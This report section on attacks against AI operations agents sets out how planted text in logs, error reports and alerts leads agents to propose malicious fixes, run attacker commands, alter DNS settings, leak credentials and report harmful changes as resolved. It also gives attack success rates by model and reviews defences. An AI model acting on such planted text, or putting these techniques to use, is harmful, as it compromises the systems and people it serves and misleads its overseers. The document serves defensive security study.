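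**The machine controller** can make true evidence disappear, which a web visitor cannot. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume an intruder who controls part of a network and can drop, delay, replay, invent or distort its telemetry. They put limits on the distortion:

T̃_t = T_t + δ_t, with ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε

Four numbers (ε, κ, Δ_max, ρ) describe the attacker. T_t is the list of measurements at time t, δ_t is what the attacker adds, and T̃_t is what the defender sees. The size of δ_t is at most ε. The attacker can falsify at most a share κ of the measurements and delay them by at most Δ_max. They can also add false records to the history from which the defence learns, up to ρ times the number of genuine ones.

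Suppose the shop collects 20 measurements and the compromised checkout server supplies four of them, so κ is 0.2. The attacker makes the server report its open connections ten minutes late. The rise in connections then seems to begin at 14:10, so the 14:00 release appears not to be the cause. The database's own count, which the attacker cannot alter, still rises from 14:00.

**The supplier** can reach the agent through its tools. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives the model a description of each tool. The attacker Podala Narasimha describes runs or takes over an MCP server and can change the tool descriptions or results at any time, so a review at installation can't rule out later tampering. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, adds suppliers who distribute plugins with hidden functions or tamper with public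 software collections. It assumes that these suppliers cannot see inside the model while it runs or defeat the host's cryptographic checks.

Shah cites a real attack of this kind on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. An attacker got a prompt into the product's code editor extension, telling the AI to delete cloud storage, shut down servers and remove user accounts.

### Knowledge, timing and persistence

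*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence, because two people with the same access can still pose very different threats.

Attackers can be graded by how much they know about the system. A black-box attacker sees only what goes in and what comes out, a gray-box attacker also knows the system's design, and a white-box attacker has full access. A web visitor often has less than black-box knowledge, since they never see the agent's report and can only guess what it concluded from changes to the site. The attacker Pandey and Bhujang describe knows that a language model reads the logs but not what instructions its owner has given it. The attacker Pasquini and colleagues describe also starts without inside knowledge, but can first scan the site to learn details such as which version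 of the web server it runs. Such details help make a false explanation convincing.

Planted text does nothing until the agent reads it, so it matters whether the attacker can start an investigation. Submitting a ticket or chat message gives the attacker the most control over timing and wording. Setting off an alert takes more effort. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, the alert went off after more than 100 failed requests within 60 seconds, and the attack itself usually produced enough failures to trigger it. Some agents run on a schedule instead, so the attacker leaves signs of trouble in the telemetry and waits for the next run.

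The shop's agent starts when checkout gets slow. A web visitor may not be able to slow checkout enough with a burst of failed requests, and would then have to wait for a real incident.

Attackers also differ in how many attempts they can make. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes an ordinary user who can send many queries, restricted only by the system's rate limit. A web visitor can keep trying for months at little risk and needs to succeed only once (the worked threat model calculates the cumulative chance of success), but a contractor who edits the same runbook ten times will probably attract attention.

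Persistent attackers can also adapt, changing their method after seeing it fail, but the studies have tested this very little. Pandey and Bhujang left out attackers who learn from the model's responses. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that replaces outsiders' words in telemetry with neutral labels, then repeated their original attacks against it. All the attacks failed, but the team had not redesigned them to get past the filter. The team argues that the defender has the advantage, since an outsider knows at most as much about the application's code as its owner does. This seems fair for a web visitor, but the argument is weaker for a contractor who helped write the logging code and remembers an odd case that the filter misses. Shah cites work in which adaptive attacks got past all eight of the prompt injection defences tested.

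### What the published studies assume

The studies of operations agents and related systems start from very different attackers:

| Study | Access the attacker starts with | What the attacker writes | What counts as harm | Assumed safe or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | The public interface | Parts of requests that the system logs | The agent chooses the attacker's fix | Poisoned documents, malicious tools |
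| Shah | Any user whose input causes an error | Text in cloud logs and error reports | The agent tries to run the planted command | Attacks on the cloud's own settings |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Public services, without credentials | Fields in security logs | A wrong label, summary or recommendation | Agents that can act |
| Manivannan and Alharthi | Working cloud credentials | File names, request details | A misleading report or unintended tool calls | The cloud provider, the model's supplier |
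| Zhang and colleagues | Some machines in the network | Those machines' telemetry, part of the history | A missed attack or a needless countermeasure | At least one trustworthy channel, the defence software |
| Podala Narasimha | Control of the agent's choices after an injection | Every tool call the agent makes | Whatever permissions and gates allow | Policy software, the identity system |

Pandey and Bhujang count a success when a model writes a misleading sentence, while Shah counts one when a model issues a command, so equal percentages in the two studies would mean very different amounts of damage. Shah's agent can call any command, and Shah notes that the results are an upper bound on the impact for agents with narrower tools. The shop's agent falls between these two cases, with three write tools and whatever gates the shop has set.

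Shah also placed the attack text directly in the logs, whereas Pasquini and colleagues had to deliver theirs through the website and counted a failed delivery as a failed attack. For a web visitor, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(the agent reads the text) × P(the agent acts on it, once read)

Shah measures only the second factor, how often the agent acts on planted text it reads. If the agent acts on half of those texts, but the shop's logs cut off long fields so that only half arrive intact, the visitor succeeds a quarter of the time. The label "any user" is also too broad for six of the 32 attacks in the test set. These sit in the output of the system that builds and tests software, which a customer would normally find hard to reach.

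If one attacker's capabilities and surfaces include all of another's (C₁ ⊆ C₂ and S₁ ⊆ S₂), the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. An attack that works for a web visitor therefore works for everyone in the shop's table, since they can all send web requests, but a defence that stops a web visitor may not stop the others. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) correctly reports that the telemetry filter "blocked these attacks", but a reader could miss that "these" limits the claim. Pasquini and colleagues state that their filter cannot stop someone who poisons the agent's other inputs or installs a malicious tool.

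Zhang and colleagues assume a trustworthy channel, but the defender may not know which channel it is. Suppose the shop compares the checkout server's metrics, the same server's logs and the database's connection count. Someone who controls the server can falsify the first two so that they agree, and a majority vote would then reject the only accurate source. The shop has to work out before an incident which sources one intruder could falsify together, and count them as one source.

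Podala Narasimha avoids the question of success rates by assuming that the injection has worked ("we grant the attacker the agent"), then examines what the agent's permissions and the surrounding gates would still prevent. The answer stays valid when the shop changes models, an advantage over a success rate measured on last year's model. But the paper reports no measurements of its framework, and it excludes the safety of what the model tells people. It therefore does not cover an engineer who approves the wrong rollback because of a misleading summary, although this may be the most likely way for an attack to succeed at the shop.

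### Is the weakest attacker the most realistic?

Pasquini and colleagues call their setting, in which the attacker has no inside knowledge and no privileged access, the "most realistic" one. They are surely right about opportunity, since far more people can send a request to the shop than can edit its wiki. Pandey and Bhujang add that getting text into the logs takes the attacker no extra effort, because services log hostile traffic anyway, and that one request can carry both a break-in attempt and the text meant to hide it.

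None of these studies counts real attacks, so they show the opportunity for this kind of attack but not how often people try it or succeed. Manivannan and Alharthi describe tricking people out of their credentials as the dominant way into cloud systems, which suggests that many intruders start with more access than a public web page gives them. The attack on Amazon Q came through the product's own software. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that the supplier is a practical concern.

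The experiments may also overstate what a web visitor can do. In the main tests by Pasquini and colleagues, the applications had no faults of their own, and the attacker's requests caused the errors that triggered the agent, so there was no real fault for it to find instead of the planted explanation. At the shop, the agent would also find a new release and a rising number of connections, and might blame those instead. However, an attacker who can trigger the agent could choose a night when nothing else is wrong.

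Stopping the web visitor is best treated as a minimum requirement for a defence, because any organisation with a public site and an agent that reads the site's logs faces this attacker. Meeting that requirement is not enough to justify giving the agent more write tools.

### Why insiders and suppliers belong in the model

The insiders who matter here are employees with wide access to documents and little access to live systems, which in many companies describes most of the staff. An employee who can already restart checkout doesn't need to fool an agent into doing it. Before the agent arrived, an insider who made a bad edit to the runbook had to fool an engineer. Now they may only have to fool the agent, whose summary then convinces the engineer. A contractor's edits also stay in place after their account is closed.

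The shop can do little if its cloud provider is hostile, and Manivannan and Alharthi sensibly leave that case out. Many suppliers are much less powerful, though. A service that looks up known software bugs would ordinarily have no way to touch checkout, but once the agent consults it, its answers reach a program that can roll back releases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, also list compromised model updates and model registries, the stores from which companies download models. An attacker who compromised either could replace the model inside the agent. Filtering tickets or logs would not help in that case, but a gate outside the model still could.

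The shop can't defend equally well against every attacker in its table. It should record which ones it leaves out and why, so that nobody mistakes an omission for a tested defence. Some of the defences are useful even if no insider ever turns hostile. Podala Narasimha includes a case with no adversary, in which the model makes a mistake or gets stuck in a loop, and the same limits on its authority contain the damage. The outdated wiki page at Amazon misled an engineer much as a malicious editor might have, so runbook edits are worth checking even in a company that trusts all its staff.

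## Logs, metrics and traces: how outsiders write into the evidence

The web visitor has less access than anyone else in the shop's table of attackers, but can type whatever they like into the voucher field at checkout. If no such voucher exists, the checkout service rejects it and writes a line to its error log. The parts of that line have different origins:

| Part of the log line | Who or what supplies it | What the visitor controls |
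|---|---|---|
| Time | The server's clock | Only when the error happens |
| Message, such as "unknown voucher" | The developers' code | Only which error to cause |
| Voucher code | The visitor | Any text the field accepts |
| Browser's name | The visitor's browser | Any text, with a suitable program |
| Network address | The connection | Only a choice among addresses they can use |

Suppose the visitor types a sentence instead of a voucher code, claiming that a conflict between the new release and the database is slowing payments and recommending a return to an older version. That version has a security hole the visitor knows how to use. The service finds no matching voucher and logs the full sentence, as it would any typing error.

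Later, the agent investigates a slow checkout and searches the log store for recent errors. A tool returns the matching lines, and the agent's software adds them to the context (the text the model works from), alongside the alert, the chart readings and the owner's instructions. The model may then repeat the visitor's explanation as its own diagnosis. The engineer reads that the logs indicate a version conflict and that a rollback would fix it, but the summary doesn't show that this evidence came from a voucher field.

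### One recorded attack

Pasquini and colleagues recorded a sequence like this on SocialNet, a social network built for testing. Their program sent a request to follow a user, with the planted text as the user's name. The web server logged an error for an unregistered user and included the full name. Many such failures together triggered an alert about the site's availability, which started the agent.

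The agent listed the available metrics, read three of them, then fetched the web server's logs, which contained the planted text. It then looked at the traces and submitted a solution that took both the cause and the fix from the planted text. It blamed the errors on an outdated web server that could not handle the site's encryption settings, and proposed installing an update from a software source that the attacker had named.

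The agent also looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. This made the attack more convincing, because an engineer who checked the version would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest of the diagnosis.

### Why error records contain users' words

Developers log failures so they can fix them, and the input that caused a failure is often the best clue. If checkout crashes only on vouchers that contain an apostrophe, an engineer has to see the voucher to work that out. For similar reasons, web servers record the address of a missing page, and login systems record the username in a failed attempt. Logs usually contain less detail about successful requests.

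AIOpsDoom, the attack tool that Pasquini and colleagues built, causes such errors automatically. It browses a site to find the places that accept input, then sends requests with the planted text in each field in turn, because it has no information about which fields the site logs. It also requests pages that don't exist.

Before language models existed, attackers used special characters to forge log entries or cut them short, usually to hide a break-in, and developers learned to remove or encode those characters. This is still worth doing, but it does not stop an attack written as an ordinary sentence in a field that may legitimately contain text.

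Other telemetry contains less text. A trace may record only the URL of each request, where codes replace spaces and punctuation and make the text hard to read. A metric is a number, so an outsider can't write a sentence into it, but can still raise it, for instance by causing hundreds of errors.

Someone who can submit measurements directly can mislead an agent without planting any text, so a filter for suspicious text would find nothing. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on threat monitoring, give the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked before. An attacker reports false failures for a sound library and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events that clients sent with those that arrived, and checking whether one source dominates the results,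 for example by supplying 90% of a tool's failures.

### Why a false explanation can work where an order fails

The planted text in Pasquini and colleagues' attack is misleading evidence, in this report's terms. It gives a cause that fits the alert and a fix that follows from that cause. The agent's goal is to resolve the incident, and following the text is an easy way to do that. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to score well on a task by taking shortcuts.

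For comparison, they tried ten ordinary prompt injection phrasings, three times each, on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. Some told the model to ignore its instructions and others asked it to play a character without rules, but none worked. In just over half of the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures, and in most of the others it ignored the text. Pandey and Bhujang also found direct overrides ineffective when they tested gpt-4o-mini on security logs, although text that gave the model a different persona did change its verdicts.

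One reason is probably that developers train models to resist familiar injections. The other is that such orders look out of place in a log, whereas an explanation of the fault is what the agent is looking for.

However, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because several of the ten phrasings were written for chatbots, with stories about a novel or a tabletop game, and a competent attacker would not put those in a server log. Open commands can still work well when they look like part of a repair procedure, as the LogJack results below show. The most important factor seems to be whether the text fits the agent's job.

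Planted text that fits the agent's task is also hard to detect. The team tested three detectors on every line the agent received: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel, a research system. The first two caught none of the planted texts and DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged a clean line. These detectors look for signs of manipulation, but a false diagnosis can be worded exactly like a true one. To tell them apart, a detector would have to know what was wrong with the system, which is what the agent is there to find out.

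### The results of 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues attacked three test applications: SocialNet, HotelReservation, and an online shop called AstronomyShop. They ran two agent designs on each application. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash adds workflow supervision and lessons from past failures. They ran each design with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to apply one of three harmful fixes: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting.

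This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. The team ran each one five times on freshly installed machines, for 180 trials. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's fix within 35 steps. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the agent's fix matched the attacker's. The team checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors.

| Varied factor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
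| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful fix | Downgrade 93%, malicious source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The overall rate was 90%. (The paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make it 89%.)

The applications differed mainly in their telemetry. In HotelReservation, outsiders could write only into traces, and URL encoding garbled the planted text so badly that the agent sometimes ignored it. AstronomyShop has a lot of telemetry that outsiders can't influence, so the agent sometimes never read a planted entry. 100 requests left only about 5 planted entries in AstronomyShop, compared with 22 in HotelReservation, but the attack still worked more often in AstronomyShop, evidently because the planted text was readable.

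The team also tested agents that run on a schedule and receive no alert. The attack worked in 11 of 15 runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant combination. An owner therefore can't rely on strict alert rules to keep this attacker out.

The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from August 2024 and April 2025, so 90% is not a good estimate for an agent built on a current model. The attack worked less often on GPT-4.1, and the team thinks more advanced models are better at detecting that the planted log lines look broken. It still worked 82% of the time on GPT-4.1 with the more careful agent design.

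The rate also counts proposals, and in the shop's case an engineer might still reject one. But the most successful of the three fixes, the downgrade, would be the hardest to reject because it looks much like the rollbacks engineers approve after a bad release.

### AIOpsShield: taking the outsiders' words out

AIOpsShield is the filter mentioned in the section on attackers. Since detectors failed, Pasquini and colleagues designed it to work without judging whether a text is malicious. It has three steps:

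1. **Find the fields.** Before the agent goes into service, the owner runs the attack tool against their own application, with a harmless marker string in place of the planted text. The program then searches all logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including altered forms such as a different encoding. Wherever it appears, an outsider can write.
2. **Derive the templates.** A language model receives each marked log line and writes a pattern that splits it into named parts, such as the time, the error code and the username. The program tests the pattern on five versions of the line with random characters in place of the marker, and asks for a new pattern if any version doesn't match. For data with a strict structure, the program derives the template without a language model.
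3. **Replace the values.** During an incident, the filter sits between the telemetry and the agent. When a line matches a template, the filter replaces the outsider's words with a neutral name such as User#12. The same value always gets the same name.

At the shop, the agent would read that Voucher#12 is unknown. It would not see what the visitor had written, but it could still see that the same voucher had failed 40 times in ten minutes, which might matter. The original logs stay intact for the engineers.

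The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When the team repeated its attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded.

To measure how much the filter hurts normal performance, they gave a Flash agent 12 tasks from a standard test set, with no attack, and ran each task three times with the filter and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 of 36 without it. A difference of one run could easily be chance, so the filter seems to do very little harm on such tasks. However, the 12 tasks involve only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on anything a customer types. If vouchers with an apostrophe crashed checkout, the filter would remove the clue. The agent would see several vouchers fail without learning what they have in common, and an engineer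 would have to read the original log.

The filter also can't catch log text that has no fixed structure for a template to match, and the setup can miss an entry point. Templates can go out of date too. The shop's 14:00 release, for example, may write error messages that didn't exist during setup. The filter changes only lines that match a template, so it would pass the new ones to the agent untouched during the kind of incident that a new release tends to cause. The shop could reduce this risk by repeating the marker test before every release. It could also withhold lines that match no template, but then the agent might miss the messages that explain the fault.

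An owner whose agent reads public-facing logs should probably still use a filter like this one, despite these limits and although the team never redesigned its attacks to get past it. The marker test is useful on its own because it gives the owner a list of the places where strangers can write to the agent.

### LogJack: commands dressed as repair instructions

Shah's LogJack tests include newer models and more direct attacks. The set has 42 texts, stored among realistic entries in real AWS resources such as logs and error reports. Ten are harmless and 32 contain a planted command, for example to widen a user's permissions, steal data, or download a program and run it. Some of the attacks are explicitly worded as overrides. Others look like a fix from a company runbook, with an invented procedure number, or split the command over several lines.

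The test program intercepted every command the agent tried to run and executed none of them. On 9 and 10 April 2026, Shah tested eight models with five trials per attack text, for a total of 160 trials per model under each of three sets of instructions. The first three columns of results below come from agents that had permission to investigate and fix issues, and the last from agents told only to report.

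| Model | Planted command, word for word | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command on harmless texts | Planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
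| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o resisted one of the openly hostile texts in all five trials, but it ran a planted command in all five trials of another text, which cited an invented procedure. Devstral's stated reason for one planted change to permissions was that the logs documented the resolution. These results support the view that an overt command can succeed if it looks like operations work.

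The harmless texts provide a baseline for the attack results. Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands about as often on harmless texts as on hostile ones, so its 15.6% rate reflects a general readiness to act at least as much as the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried no dangerous commands on the harmless texts but tried them in 19.4% of the attack trials. The planted text therefore seems to have changed its behaviour, although the model never copied the planted command. Shah had not validated the list of text patterns used to identify dangerous commands, so some of these commands may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

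Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 115 of its 160 trials, much more often than most models, but still tried dangerous commands in 31. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest, which would have altered a production setting.

Some of the harmless texts were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs already made. An agent that repeats such repairs is dangerous even without an attacker. At the shop, it might find last year's note about raising the connection limit and raise it again.

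A one-sentence instruction to report findings and not execute fixes cut the rate at which seven of the eight models ran the planted command to below 2%, and no model tried a dangerous command when the text was harmless. But Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, because the agent still had its tools. Removing the write tools would have reduced the rate to zero for every model. Neither measure prevents a false diagnosis from reaching the engineer, an outcome LogJack doesn't count.

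Shah also tested commercial detectors on the 32 attack texts. Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none. An open-source classifier caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless text. Amazon's did not inspect tool results. The detectors did recognise the same planted texts when Shah removed the surrounding log formatting, apparently because the timestamps, service names and error codes had made the whole entry look routine. An owner who already splits log lines into fields, as AIOpsShield does, could therefore run a detector on only the field an outsider can write to. This should help against planted commands, but less against a plausible false diagnosis.

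Shah reported the failure to Google, which replied that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its reward programme.

### Tenet's demonstrations: public keys and blocked requests

In June and August 2026 the Israeli start-up Tenet Security demonstrated similar attacks on products that many companies use. Tenet sells software that blocks harmful actions by AI agents, so it benefits when such attacks look common and hard to stop by other means. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records that the company had raised $6 million and that nobody had yet reported an actual incident.

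**Agentjacking**, the June attack, starts with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. The key for sending these reports is often public, as the section on attackers explained. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), an attacker can use the key to submit a made-up error with a fake fix, formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report and runs the attacker's program on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions. The attacker can then reach cloud keys and access tokens.

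Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys and reports that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors in controlled tests. An exposed key creates this risk only if the organisation also has an agent that reads the error reports and can run commands, so some of the 2,388 may not be at risk.

AIOpsShield would probably be of little use for browser error reports. It relies on outsiders' text being a small, dispensable part of each entry. Almost everything in a browser's error report comes from outside, so replacing it all would leave the agent nothing to investigate.

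According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the planted code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted text. In LogJack, by contrast, the instruction "do not execute any fixes" stopped most models. A model can follow that instruction without judging where a text came from. To ignore untrusted text, it first has to recognise which text is untrusted, and the attacker has disguised it.

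GhostJacking, which Tenet presented at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August, extends the method to two more products. In the most striking case, an attacker sends a request that is certain to be blocked by the firewall of Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for a large share of the internet. The attacker plants text in the request's field for the browser's name. The firewall protects the website by blocking the request, but it also copies that field into its log word for word, which exposes any agent that reads the log to the planted text.

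SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes log text that resembles a security scanner's finding about the company's DNS settings, the records that direct visitors and email to the right servers. To fix the supposed problem, the agent points the settings at the attacker's domain. It then reports the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

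The other new target was Datadog, a monitoring service. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys, which an attacker can use to plant a false urgent alert. When an engineer asked an agent to check for errors, the agent ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials.

SC Media gives the more useful estimate of exposure to ghostjacking, at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to be based on customer numbers, since 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A customer is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can change settings.

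In August Tenet also showed a version of the Sentry attack that passes through two agents. Sentry's own error-analysis agent, Seer, reads the fake report and includes the attacker's fix in its analysis. A coding agent such as Cursor then receives the fix as a finding from a trusted agent and runs it. The shop would face the same problem if it passed its operations agent's diagnoses to a coding agent, a setup AWS describes. Filtering the logs that the coding agent reads would not help, because the planted fix arrives through the diagnosis.

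Tenet reported its findings to the three companies in June. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Sentry soon added a filter for one planted text but declined a deeper fix as "technically not defensible". (The byline appears to belong to an AI writer, so the quotation may be unreliable.) A filter for one text does little against an attacker who can reword it. Tenet says the platforms acknowledge that they can't fix the problem on their side. The section on trust boundaries discusses who should. Anthropic patched a separate flaw that Tenet had found in its desktop program, through which a poisoned document could send data out.

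Tenet's first recommendation is to block agents' outgoing network access by default. That would stop the downloads in the Sentry and Datadog attacks. It would probably not stop the DNS change, which the agent makes through a Cloudflare tool it has permission to use. To prevent that, the owner would need to remove the tool or require a person to approve each change.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% in one test and failed nine times in ten in another

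Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of LogJack's planted commands in 160 trials, but Tenet's attack worked on it about 90% of the time. Both results can be correct because the tests differ in at least three ways.

The most important difference is how the attacker chose the words. Shah wrote LogJack's 32 texts in advance and gave the same ones to all eight models, so its 0% for Sonnet is the success rate of texts that nobody had adjusted to that model. Tenet used one AI session to attack another, as SecurityWeek reports. Each refusal revealed something about the wording the target would accept, and the attacking session tried again until the target ran the attack. If Tenet developed the Cloudflare text this way, its 90% is the success rate of a text selected because it worked.

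The two tests also define success differently. LogJack counted an attack as successful only if the first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly, so its 0% excludes the 19.4% of trials in which Sonnet tried other dangerous commands. Some of those might have counted as successes if Shah had scored harmful outcomes. Tenet counted whether the attack achieved its purpose.

Finally, the agents differed. Shah gave the model a short set of instructions and five general tools. Tenet attacked Claude Code, a finished product with its own instructions, which was connected to Cloudflare and had been asked to review security events. Correcting a reported DNS fault may have looked like a normal part of that job. The published accounts don't separate these causes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. "Nine times out of ten" may be based on as few as ten attempts.

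For an owner choosing a model, LogJack's 0% is good evidence that Sonnet resists those 32 texts better than the other seven models, but weak evidence about an attacker who keeps rewording. The shop's web visitor never sees the agent's refusals, but if they can guess which product the shop uses, they can set up their own copy, practise on it as Tenet did, and send the shop only the wording that works.

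## Dashboards, alerts and summaries: how a derived view can mislead

The shop's agent starts from an alert, looks at a dashboard, and writes a summary for the engineer. Software derives all three from telemetry, so they inherit the telemetry's weaknesses, and they also hide them. A response-time chart may condense 10,000 requests into one point, which makes it useful but removes any sign of who sent the requests. An engineer who would question a strange log line may accept the chart because a colleague built it and it looks the same as it did yesterday.

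### Moving a number past a threshold

Suppose the shop adds an alert that goes off when more than 5% of checkout requests fail within five minutes. On a normal afternoon, 10 of 1,000 requests fail. A web visitor who sends x more requests that are certain to fail, for instance with invented voucher codes, changes the failure rate to

(10 + x) / (1,000 + x)

Suppose an alert starts an agent when more than 5% of payment requests fail. If 10 of 1,000 requests would normally fail, a visitor can trigger the alert by sending 43 more that fail. At night, when perhaps 1 of 100 requests fails, five are enough. The visitor can therefore choose when the agent starts. The requests happened and the failure rate is correct, but the obvious conclusion, that customers can't pay, is false.

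Similar arithmetic can keep an alert from going off. The shop's original alert is based on response times. A visitor may be unable to slow the site down, but may be able to hide a real slowdown if the alert uses the average over all requests. Suppose it goes off when that average exceeds two seconds, and 100 orders are taking eight seconds each. If the visitor adds 308 requests that the service rejects in 0.05 seconds each, the average falls just below two seconds, and the alert doesn't wake the engineer even though the orders are still taking eight seconds.

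Alerts are harder to manipulate if they count something expensive to fake. A visitor can cause failures for free but can't add completed payments without paying. An alert on a drop in completed payments would therefore catch the slowdown that the average hides, although it may also go off on quiet nights.

### From a planted line to a written summary

A chart applies a fixed formula, whereas a model writing a summary selects what to include, so planted text has more to influence. Pandey and Bhujang compared labelling with summarising, using gpt-4o-mini and 120 synthetic log entries that recorded attacks. They added text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict that the activity was harmless. The model labelled 17% of the entries harmless, but 96% of its summaries left out the attack, played it down or accepted the false verdict.

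By Pandey and Bhujang's count, none of these summaries carried an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that searches for such labels would have missed them all. One summary printed in the paper does describe the traffic as classified as benign, so the count may be too low. Marking the log fields as untrusted data reduced the attack's success rate to 75%, and adding a keyword filter reduced it to 27%. When they instead marked the fields and made the model choose its output from a set of fixed sentences, the attack still worked 38% of the time, because the planted text had changed the model's reading of the log before it chose a sentence.

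The number of log entries given to the model also matters. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 2,250 runs with five small open models, in which planted text was meant to make the model include an attacker's email address in the summary as the contact for the incident. The attack worked in 16.1% of runs overall, but in 60.4% when one of the ten entries in the collection was planted. With one planted entry among 50, it never worked, although the model received that entry every time. With one among 100, the search step never retrieved the planted entry.

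This attack works best on small batches, and an agent that investigates well tends to create them by narrowing its search. The shop's agent, for example, would narrow its search to checkout errors around 14:20. Making it read more logs would be a poor defence, since the attacker can write text that matches the search.

A false summary can also spread further than the log line it came from. In August's GhostJacking demonstration, a second agent trusted planted text because the first agent had passed it on as a finding.

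### Karanjai and colleagues' tests on network logs

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) tested how often planted text misleads three production models that read network logs. The test set represents the logs that security teams now give to models for summaries, alert triage and threat investigation. Of its 12,847 entries, 2,569 (20%) contained text planted to conceal activity, raise a false alarm, extract information or take over the model's output. At the shop, a false alarm could lead the agent to investigate a nonexistent intruder while checkout stays slow.

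Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%. They still succeeded 76.4% of the time when the team split the planted text over several log entries. A filter that checks entries one at a time finds only harmless fragments, but the model reads them together and can reassemble the message. At the shop, a visitor could spread a false explanation over several voucher codes. AIOpsShield, which replaces outsiders' words with neutral names, should work better against this because it doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack.

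Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filtering, stricter instructions to the model and validation of its output. This cut the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. These figures imply a starting rate of about 87.5%, so the reduction seems to be measured from near the highest rate, not the average. A rate of 8.4% may be tolerable if an engineer compares the summary with the logs before acting. It is too high if the summary triggers a rollback automatically, because an outsider can keep trying. Karanjai and colleagues also conclude that people should keep overseeing security-critical decisions.

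These percentages don't predict what would happen at a particular company. *The blind sentinel* found rates from 0% to 60.4% by changing only the number of entries and how many of them were planted. An owner has to test their own pipeline, including the stages before the model. Seymour took this approach in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, and traced which attacker-written fields make it into a company's log store and reach its agents.

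### Google's log assistant

Gemini Cloud Assist is a Google tool that explains a customer's cloud logs. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how the security company attacked it by sending a web request to a test victim's cloud program, with text planted in the User-Agent field, which normally identifies the browser. When the victim pressed the button to explain a log entry, the assistant's summary included the attacker's phishing link. An ordinary question, such as why an app was failing for some users, could also trigger the attack.

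The screen hid the planted text unless the victim opened a field called "Additional prompt details". The victim therefore saw the attacker's link inside Google's own product, with no sign that a stranger had written it. Tenable also argued that an attacker could have made the assistant look up the victim's cloud resources and put the results into the link, but it demonstrated only phishing.

Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google told the company in March 2025 that it had fixed it. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the risk as medium and reports that the assistant no longer displays clickable links in log summaries. This makes phishing harder, but an attacker could still cause a false diagnosis without a link. Liv Matan, who found the flaw, also examined Microsoft's Azure Copilot for a 2025 talk, *Read Between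 The Logs*, and judged it not yet mature enough to be susceptible. If he is right, Copilot was safe because its capabilities were limited, and new features could make it vulnerable.

### Summaries with altered facts

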